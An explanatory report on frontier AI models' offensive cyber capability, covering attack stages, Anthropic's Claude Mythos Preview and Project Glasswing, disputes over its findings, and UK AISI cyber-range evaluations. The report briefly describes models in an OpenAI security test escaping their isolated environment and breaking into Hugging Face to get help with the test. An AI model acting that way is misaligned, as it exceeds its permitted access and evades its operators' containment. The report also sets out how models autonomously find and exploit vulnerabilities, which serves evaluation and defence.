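# Frontier AI models as offensive cyber weapons: government assessments and summit diplomacy

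## What a frontier model contributes to a cyberattack

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People use these models to draft letters, analyse data and, increasingly, write software. A model that is good at working with software can also find and exploit flaws in it. The question of when a general-purpose model counts as an offensive weapon became urgent in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and several governments have had to consider it since. Frontier models resemble both weapons and office software, and the classification matters because governments keep weapons secret, restrict their export and negotiate over them with rivals, but rarely do any of this with office software.

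In September 2026 the American defence contractor Booz Allen published the first rankings in its *Cyber Weapon Index*, which scores how well general-purpose models find vulnerabilities and carry out attacks on their own in a controlled network. The company sells cyber services, so it has a commercial interest in describing models as weapons. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the attacker instead. It holds that a skill becomes dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible route to harm. Following one attack from start to finish helps show which constraints a model weakens.

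### The stages of an attack

In a hypothetical attack, a criminal group wants to extort money from a hospital and starts with no access to its network. Security specialists often divide such an attack into seven stages, using a scheme from the arms maker Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks and listed examples from across these stages. In 2021, before frontier models could help with any stage of an attack, a criminal gang crippled the computer systems of Ireland's public health service, and that attack serves as the human baseline.

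Reconnaissance means learning about the target. A person would read the hospital's staff lists, work out which of its machines can be reached from the internet, and look up published flaws in those machines' software. The work is dull, so people cut it short, but a model can check every machine. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has seen attackers use AI tools this way. The tools search exhaustively, cost little to run, and can take only minutes to find a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. At the invented hospital, the model finds an old server that staff once used for remote access.

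The group now needs a way through the server's software. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use to break its security. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. If the software's maker has no fix yet, the vulnerability is a zero-day. Discovering a zero-day can take months of expert research, as Rodriguez and colleagues note, and the need for such effort used to confine complex attacks to well-resourced groups. Models have reduced that time. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, an NCSC official describes the British government using them to find vulnerabilities "that would have taken weeks or months to find".

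The hospital is an easier target than that. The server's maker released a fix long ago but nobody installed it, so the attackers don't need a zero-day. They only need to get in before the IT staff install the update. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC reported that attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of disclosure, and it expected AI to shorten that time further.

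Attackers get into a system during delivery and exploitation. The gang in the Irish attack got in by email when an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to a message on 18 March, according to The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack*. Someone had to write a believable message, and a model can write a fluent, personal one for every employee at hardly any extra cost. An attack on the old server doesn't need a message. The model can run the exploit, read the resulting error, correct the attempt and try again, which used to take a specialist.

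Once inside, an attacker installs software that survives a restart and directs it from machines elsewhere ("command and control"). Computing's *Irish health service missed several chances to stop devastating ransomware attack* describes how the gang that attacked the Irish health service then took over administrator accounts, reached servers, spread to individual hospitals and copied data out. Models have changed this long middle part of an attack the most. Each step depends on what the previous one revealed, so people had to decide what to do next. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) found no evidence that a language model could complete several stages without human intervention. Two years later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos had taken over a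 small simulated company network from start to finish.

Speed matters because defenders need time to notice an attack. The gang in the Irish attack spent eight weeks inside the network, and RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that several hospitals saw malicious activity during that time but missed its significance. A faster attacker gives defenders fewer chances to notice. But the AI tools that criminals now use are noisy, and the NCSC considers them easy to detect, though it warns that later ones may not be.

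The final stage is the effect. On 14 May the gang set off ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment to restore them. Thirty-one of the health service's 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, from surgery to radiotherapy, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The health service put the cost at about €100 million. A model adds least at this stage, because ransomware is old and the damage depends largely on the hospital's backups and on how long its wards can work on paper. A model can still pick out the sensitive files from those stolen, a use Rodriguez and colleagues recorded.

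Investigators found that the gang in the Irish case had relied on fairly well-known techniques and software. Criminals could close hospitals before frontier models existed, so a model's contribution is how much more an attacker can do with it than with the other tools available. This is usually called uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues separate capability uplift, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which raises the scale and speed of attacks. They expect the main danger to come from a sharp fall in the cost of stages that used to be expensive.

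Attacks observed up to late 2026 fit the throughput account better. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that attacks will gain speed, scale and efficiency, with little change in what attackers want. In a November post, the agency said that none of the weaknesses it had seen AI tools exploit were new, but it credited the tools with "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true because AI tools can expose old weaknesses that attackers previously didn't bother to look for. For example, a hospital that was safe because nobody would look for its forgotten server has lost that protection, even if the server, the flaw and the exploit are all years old.

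### The same skill in defence

If the hospital's own staff had run that search a month earlier, they would have found the same server and switched it off. Specialists call this dual use. The overlap between attack and defense is unusually large in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders do the same work until one writes an exploit and the other writes a fix. A developer who trained a model to be bad at finding flaws would take that skill away from both.

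Frontier models have produced substantial results for defenders. In a British government trial named Project DROMOS, they searched live government systems and found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). CSIS cites an American research competition in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. After an intrusion, the AI company Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours, a job it would have expected to take days.

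Whether attackers or defenders gain more is disputed, even within one agency. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argued in September 2026 that attack is easier to automate. Martin (2026) sets out the reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An exploit either works or doesn't, and automated tools do well with such a clear signal. Defence has no such signal, and its mistakes affect live systems. A bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Hospitals are close to the worst case for defenders because they cannot casually restart the machines in an operating theatre.

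Six weeks later, the NCSC's annual review said that defenders have the "structural advantage" because they own the network, can monitor and alter it, and decide what normal behaviour looks like, but that this advantage depends on investment and disciplined use. Chismon was describing the near term. Together, the two positions imply a dangerous period whose length depends on how quickly ordinary organisations fix old weaknesses.

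### Capability and weapon

Besides skill, the hospital attack required access to the target, or a way to get it, and infrastructure, meaning machines to attack from and accounts to receive the ransom. It also required an operator to choose the hospital and pay the bills, and an intention to do harm. CSIS pictures these resources as rungs on a ladder and the harmful outcome as a gate above the ground. Every attacker starts with some rungs in place, and a model adds more. An established ransomware gang may need only one more rung to reach the gate, while a novice with no infrastructure may still be well short of it even with a model's help.

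Testing a model on its own therefore cannot settle whether it is a weapon, because the risk also depends on who uses it. AI companies partly acknowledge this in their own rules. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, compared the thresholds at which member companies consider a model's cyber abilities dangerous. Two recurring tests are whether the model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and whether it can complete an attack without human intervention. OpenAI, for example, reserves its "Critical" level for models that can, among other things, build working zero-day exploits unaided for many well-protected critical systems. The Forum concedes that there is no agreed definition of "significant" help.

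The Forum also found that company thresholds generally don't cover highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. Governments worry about these groups. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports the NCSC chief's estimate that three-quarters of the past year's attacks on British critical infrastructure, which includes hospitals, trace back to hostile states. A company and a government can therefore reach different verdicts on the same model even when they agree on what it can do.

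There is still a case for controlling capability itself. Officials can test models but cannot see intentions. Safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block harmful requests) hold only while the developer controls access. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. The NCSC names cheap open models as one reason for the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks. Models can also cause harm without a hostile operator. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its own security tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face to get help with the test. CSIS treats the episode as an early case of a model climbing most of the ladder towards a goal its operators did not intend.

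### What each kind of evidence can prove

The evidence for claims about these models varies greatly in strength. The weakest evidence comes from isolated tasks, chiefly capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking exercises that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string. Solving one proves little beyond a specific skill. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the tester tells the model what to look for, that published solutions may have been in its training data, and that companies equip their models differently, which makes scores hard to compare.

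A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a whole attack can run safely. Success on a range shows that a model can link many steps together but, given how testers have usually built ranges, not that it would get past people trying to stop it. In the Mythos test, AISI gave the model network access, included no active defenders and set no penalty for triggering alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems.

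Trials on real systems, such as working government networks, test whether a model can find serious flaws amid real clutter rather than in an artificial target. But the testers have permission, often know the network, and seldom publish enough for outsiders to judge how much the human experts contributed. To measure uplift, researchers need a controlled trial that gives one group the model and another group only ordinary tools.

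Observed attacks are the strongest kind of public evidence, because they show that someone had the access, the infrastructure and the will to attack, as well as the model. But investigators have to reconstruct an attack from whatever traces the attacker left, and they may be unable to tell how much the model did or who was behind it, which is the problem of attribution. Noisy attacks are also more likely to be discovered than quiet ones. A lack of observed attacks proves little about what models can do. In September 2026 observers had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes, but by late November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September.

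Unpublished intelligence is hard to place in this order because it may reveal an attack that no victim reported, or a government's plans, which no test can show, but outsiders cannot check it. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public material, and readers have to take the mixture on trust. The agency does tie words such as "unlikely" to fixed ranges of probability. These judgements also go out of date quickly. In May 2025 the agency thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to be needed throughout. In December 2026 it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

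Besides AISI, which has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, three agencies matter most in what follows. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests frontier models for the American government. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps defend US networks. In September 2026 it joined two other agencies in publicly warning that Chinese companies were training their models on the outputs of American ones, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). China's Ministry of State Security runs the country's intelligence and secret police apparatus. It reports to the Communist Party's top political-legal body, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Because the NSA and the Chinese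 ministry also spy, their public warnings might serve other purposes too.

### How summits and readouts work

Officials do most of the work on a summit topic before the presidents meet. They spend weeks settling the agenda and bargaining over wording, and the leaders usually confirm what their staffs have prepared or decide the few points left open. Poor preparation can prevent progress. The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little, and Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes this to mismatched expectations. The US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted relief from export controls.

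After the meeting, each government publishes a readout, which is its own account of what happened, and may add a fact sheet listing specific results such as purchases or new channels of communication. A government can issue both documents without the other's consent, but a joint statement requires the two to agree on the wording, which makes it harder to get and more valuable. Where the leaders have agreed only on a principle, they often hand it to a working group of officials, who must decide who will talk to whom, how often and about what. Many summit promises succeed or fail at this stage, months later and with little publicity.

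Two governments' readouts of the same meeting can differ without either being false. Suppose one president says that AI-assisted attacks on hospitals must stop, and the other replies that the matter deserves study. The first government may report an agreement to protect hospitals, while the second reports an exchange of views on technology or omits the subject to make room for trade. Each government writes in its own language for its own public and allies, and outsiders have no transcript to check the readouts against. A commitment that appears in both readouts is fairly solid. If it appears in only one, it shows what that government wanted on the record, and its absence from the other is weak evidence that nobody raised it.

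## Claude Mythos Preview and the dispute over its danger

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Mythos was a general-purpose model that Anthropic had not trained specifically to hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical report of the same day, attributed its hacking skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The report said that Mythos could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and that it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Security researchers have since argued about how new these capabilities were and whether holding the model back made anyone safer.

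### What Anthropic said the model had done

Researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model then worked with almost no human involvement. It first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies then worked through the files, starting with the highest rated, and a final copy checked the reports and threw out the trivial ones.

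The oldest flaw that Anthropic named was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls. The bug let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs of the model over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which handles video for a large share of the internet, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues did not consider that flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

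The most serious named example was a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service of FreeBSD, another operating system used on servers. Mythos found the flaw and, within several hours, wrote an exploit that gave an attacker anywhere on the internet full control of the machine. An outside company had shown that Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

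The difference between the two models was largest in exploit writing. Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser and succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos, the model produced 181 working exploits. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that confines a compromised web page, so these exploits would not have taken over a real user's computer on their own. Mythos also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not get past the system's other defences to exploit them. Its Linux exploits succeeded only from an ordinary user account already on the machine, by chaining together as many as four flaws.

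Anthropic also reported that engineers with no security training had asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. That would be the kind of capability uplift governments fear most, but it is an anecdote about employees of an AI company, with no count of failed attempts or comparison group.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities had no fix yet, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes instead. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a document. It lets the company prove later that it held a particular report when it published the hash, but not that the report was correct.

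### Project Glasswing and the case for restricted release

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also promised up to $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

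Anthropic expected many other developers to have equally skilled models within six to 12 months of June, and thought that some might release them without effective safeguards. It therefore reasoned that organisations whose software many others depend on should get such a model first, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own code and their users could install the fixes. Attackers would then find fewer flaws once similar models became common. Meanwhile, Anthropic is working on safeguards strong enough to let it make its own model available to everyone.

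The plan works only if the head start lasts long enough and the fixes reach the machines that need them. The second condition soon proved hard to meet. In May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The company wrote that security was now held back by the work of confirming, reporting and fixing flaws rather than by finding them, and that some open-source maintainers had asked it to slow down.

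*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that, as of 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers and knew of 97 fixes. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 fixes (Anthropic, 2026). The share known to be fixed had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number with no known fix had tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because some reports are false alarms and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. They also leave out the repairs that Glasswing partners made to their own products. Still, there was also a queue of nearly 38,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which outside firms had reviewed about 6,400.

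Attackers can still exploit a flaw after a fast fix, as happened with Ghost, a program for running blogs and newsletters. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*, Claude found a critical flaw in Ghost on 15 February 2026, Anthropic told the maintainers the same day, and they released a fix on 16 February. The discovery came seven weeks before the Mythos announcement, and the record doesn't specify which version of Claude made it. In early May the Chinese security company Qianxin began to see hacked Ghost sites, and it eventually identified more than 700, including sites belonging to Harvard and Oxford, according to SecurityWeek's *Ghost CMS Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Over 700 Websites*. The attackers got in because the sites' owners had not installed the update, which was more than two months old.

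A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A restricted release protects people who install updates promptly, but those who install them late may be worse off for a while, because the programme produces a stream of fixes that attackers can study.

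### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI released its GPT-5.5 model to the public in late April, about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, but on 7 May it offered a variant called GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, so that they can analyse malicious software or test whether a fix works. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also carry out authorised attacks, such as penetration tests that organisations commission on their own systems, under stricter identity checks and monitoring.

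OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, while OpenAI sold a similarly skilled model to everyone but restricted how its hacking skill could be used. A source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on a par with Mythos, and Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) noted that one major test put Mythos narrowly ahead. If the models were that close, Anthropic's head start in general hacking skill lasted about two weeks, and after that the public depended on OpenAI's safeguards. Anthropic held in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos.

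OpenAI's approach reached more defenders. The company had already opened an earlier variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of developers, according to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*. Anthropic followed in October, announcing three tiers of access for verified security professionals, each of which included a newer Mythos model.

### Whether other models could do the same

If older or freely downloadable models could already do what Mythos did, restricting it would achieve little. Fort, who works for AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, made this case in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* within two days of the announcement. He gave eight small, cheap models, several of them open-weight, only the faulty functions from FreeBSD and OpenBSD, explained what the functions did, and asked the models to look for flaws. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw. Only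 one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, and the prompt for that test had pointed to the operation that went wrong. Fort concluded that the advantage in this field comes from the system built around a model, which chooses where to look and checks the results.

Fort noted that he had not shown open models finding and exploiting the flaws from start to finish, a caveat that many people who cited him left out. A reader also found that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability when given the repaired FreeBSD code. When Fort reran the experiment with six models, only one reliably recognised that the repair had worked, and three raised a false alarm every time. A model that calls almost everything vulnerable will also flag the real vulnerabilities, so the perfect score on FreeBSD is weaker evidence of skill than it first appeared.

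Two other security companies, each with products to sell, then ran tests that gave the models fewer hints. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tried five models, eight times each, on the whole file that contained each flaw and then on the faulty function alone. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Vidoc told the models which file to examine but had them divide it into pieces and examine each separately.

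| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | Faulty function, with context and hints | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep | Whole file | Main finding in 2 of 40 tries | Main finding in 1 of 40 tries, incomplete |
| Semgrep | Faulty function only | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified it in every try | Mostly partial answers |
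| Vidoc Security | Whole file, divided up by the model | Both models, 3 of 3 tries | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 tries, GPT-5.4 in none |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file tries and found it in all three of Vidoc's. The model was the same, so the difference probably came from the way Vidoc organised the search, which supports Fort's main point. But Vidoc had already picked the right file, whereas Mythos had to choose among all the files in an operating system. Vidoc's models had only partial success with two other flaws that Anthropic had published, in FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

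Public records also support the sceptics on finding flaws. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, pointed to a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

No model built an exploit in these tests. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, that this ability had worried them most, and Semgrep's *Mythos* agrees that it was the model's biggest advance. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester, cites ExploitBench, which measures how far models can turn browser flaws into exploits. Mythos reached full control on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. Anthropic supported the benchmark's development, which is a reason for some caution, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by test design. The claim that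 other models could do the same is therefore fairly well supported for finding flaws, at least when someone organises the search, but poorly supported for exploiting them.

### How serious the findings were

Anthropic's headline numbers relied on the model's own severity ratings. In April, human reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the rating in 89% of cases. In a larger check reported in May, reviewers examined 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real vulnerabilities, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 open-source flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical at the time would be that serious.

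About five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers. Of the findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's ledger listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202), although Anthropic claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard. Most of the reported flaws seem to be real, but Anthropic's counts of "critical" flaws should be reduced by a third or more, and its bookkeeping made the totals hard to check.

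Results also varied widely between programs. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. He never received the access Anthropic had promised, so someone else scanned curl with Mythos for him. The scan reported five vulnerabilities, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real but low-severity flaw. In an 11 May blog post quoted on Bubbles, Stenberg wrote that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

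Later disclosures weakened the reply from Mythos's defenders that curl, one of the most heavily inspected programs in the world, had little left to find. Axios reported in *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) that curl had disclosed 18 more vulnerabilities by the end of June, six of them found by AISLE. In the autumn, Stenberg announced another batch in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), including one serious enough to bring the next release forward. There was clearly more to find, although some of these flaws may have been in newer code and one scan is not an exhaustive search.

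Firefox is the strongest example on the other side. Its maker, Mozilla, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos in a single release, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found for a release shortly before. In the post quoted in LWN's *Firefox*, Mozilla wrote that it had found no kind of flaw that humans could spot and Mythos could not. That is too strong as a general rule, because Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos 15th of 17 by the share of known cases it caught of one common type of web flaw. However, Semgrep scored Mythos differently from the others and ran it inside a product set up to look for many types of flaw at once.

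### The charge of marketing

When a company calls its product too dangerous to release, it also advertises that product. Anthropic had competitors, and it had set a price for Glasswing members to pay once their free credits ran out. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* went further and suggested that an older model might have found the FreeBSD flaw, because FreeBSD's own notice credited only "Claude". Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who had reported the flaw, later confirmed that Mythos had found it, and the blog added a correction.

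Another early objection was that the project had produced few visible results. In April, VulnCheck counted 40 officially catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of them explicitly to Glasswing. This objection largely no longer holds, because by November Anthropic's dashboard listed 230 such entries, though that total covers all Claude models.

The critics had interests too. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Mythos marketing hype, relying mainly on research by AISLE, which he advises, according to the penetration tester's essay. The most credible evidence comes from people with less at stake, and it is mixed. Stenberg saw nothing special. XBOW, a company that tests websites for flaws, called Mythos "a major advance" but thought the cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most work. In AISI's tests, Mythos was the first model to complete both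 simulated network attacks, which also suggests that Anthropic's announcement had some substance, even if the publicity served its sales.

### Whether attack or defence gains more

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the long run, though they concede that attackers may gain first. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. When fuzzers spread, security specialists worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster, and attackers did. Today defenders run fuzzers constantly on important open-source software, and most people in the field consider them beneficial.

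The optimistic argument depends on several premises, including that a program contains a limited number of flaws, so every repair leaves fewer for attackers. Mozilla took this view in its post "The zero-days are numbered". This premise is most plausible for code that rarely changes, because new code brings new flaws. The history of curl also suggests that each new tool finds some flaws that the last one missed. The best reply is that developers can run the same models on new code before they release it, so that fewer flaws reach the public.

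Defenders also have to look for flaws before attackers do. They can see their own source code before anyone else does, and XBOW found Mythos particularly strong when it could read the source. This advantage is smaller for open-source software, which attackers can read too. Mythos could also reconstruct readable code from finished commercial programs. For software already in use, looking first therefore depends on defenders having a better model than attackers for a while. That period may be short. AISI found one Chinese open-weight model about level with an American model released five months earlier, though it did not assume that open models would match Mythos as quickly.

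The next premise is that finding a flaw leads to fixing it. Companies that repair their own code have done this well. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic scanning product used a public model to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, which helps explain why only an eighth of the flaws reported to them had a known fix by November. Users also have to install the fix, which the owners of those 700 Ghost sites did not do.

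The pessimistic argument focuses on these last two steps because attackers can skip them, which fits Chismon's view that attack is easier to automate than defence. Some defences work mainly by making an attack tedious. Carlini and colleagues expect these to weaken against attackers who use AI, because tedium doesn't slow a model down, while barriers that actually block an attack should keep their value. Mythos failed to break into Linux remotely, which supports that distinction.

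Most of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different software in mind. A browser maker can find a flaw, fix it and update users automatically, so a model like Mythos favours the defender and a few months of exclusive access are worth having. The same model favours the attacker when volunteers write the fixes and owners install them by hand. That advantage lasts until the backlog of fixes clears, and the backlog grew between May and November.

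## Britain's tests of AI models in simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't sell models or security products, so its tests are the most useful public check on companies' claims about their models' hacking skill. It relies on those companies to provide models, often before release, and to let it switch off the filters that would block an attack, so it isn't fully independent of them. In April 2026, the best model it had tested completed an attack on a weakly protected simulated network in three of ten attempts. In December, it reported that two newer models had broken into a much better protected network in every run that finished.

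### How AISI measures hacking skill

AISI starts with capture-the-flag tasks, each of which tests a narrow skill, such as breaking into a web application or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Its suite has 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI calls the levels technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert.

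A language model only produces text, so AISI connects it to a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The model can then use those results to choose its next command. AISI limits each attempt to a set number of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). In its April tests, the limit was 2.5 million tokens on the two easier levels and 50 million on the two harder ones. For each recent model, AISI reported the success rate at each level, averaged over five runs.

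The token budget affects scores considerably, because a model with more tokens can test more ideas and recover from more mistakes. AISI found that raising the budget changes which tasks models can solve and how fast the field appears to improve.

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine such skills. For its first two ranges, AISI's experts built a network of machines and services and planted a chain of vulnerabilities in it, so that each successful step made the next one possible. The model starts with initial access to the network, as if it had already got past the outer defences, and works without human help. AISI usually gave the leading models ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It recorded how many steps the model completed in each attempt and whether the model reached the end.

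### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In April, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert tasks. No model had solved any task at that level before April 2025. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, and Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos 68.6% on the expert tasks in AISI's advanced suite, a difference too small to rank the two.

Mythos stood out more on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, half the total. Measured by average steps, the improvement was smaller than the news of a first complete attack suggested.

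AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos failed the test in April, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure showed little about how it would handle industrial machinery.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, so the ability was not confined to one company. AISI had tested an earlier version of Mythos under the same name a month before, and it warned that later versions of a model can noticeably change AISI's estimates. A government that tests a model only once may therefore soon have an outdated result.

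Ten attempts is a small sample. If a model has a fixed chance of finishing the range, the 95% confidence interval for that chance is about 7% to 65% after three successes in ten, and about 26% to 88% after six. These intervals overlap so much that luck could easily explain the newer version's better score on The Last Ones. If both versions had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, their results would still differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version's completion of Cooling Tower is a further sign that it was stronger, though its three successes there leave just as much uncertainty about its success rate.

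An attacker who fails can try again, so a 30% success rate per attempt understates the chance of eventual success. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), and the first success takes between three and four attempts on average. The small sample makes these figures uncertain. If the underlying rate were 7%, five attempts would produce at least one success only about 30% of the time, while at 65% they would almost always do so.

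The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that attempts are independent. On the range, every attempt begins on a fresh network, and nobody remembers the last one. In a real company, a failed attempt may set off an alarm that makes the next one harder, or the same obstacle may stop the model every time. An attacker who needs to get into one particular ministry faces both problems. A ransomware gang has an easier time because it can spread its five attempts across five hospitals and extort whichever one it gets into.

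The networks were arguably too easy, with planted vulnerabilities and no defences, an objection AISI itself raised in April. It added that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models from one another, and it promised hardened networks with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

### Time horizons

AISI keeps replacing tests that have become too easy, so scores on successive tests don't show how fast models are improving. To measure the pace, it estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The model itself might take more or less time.

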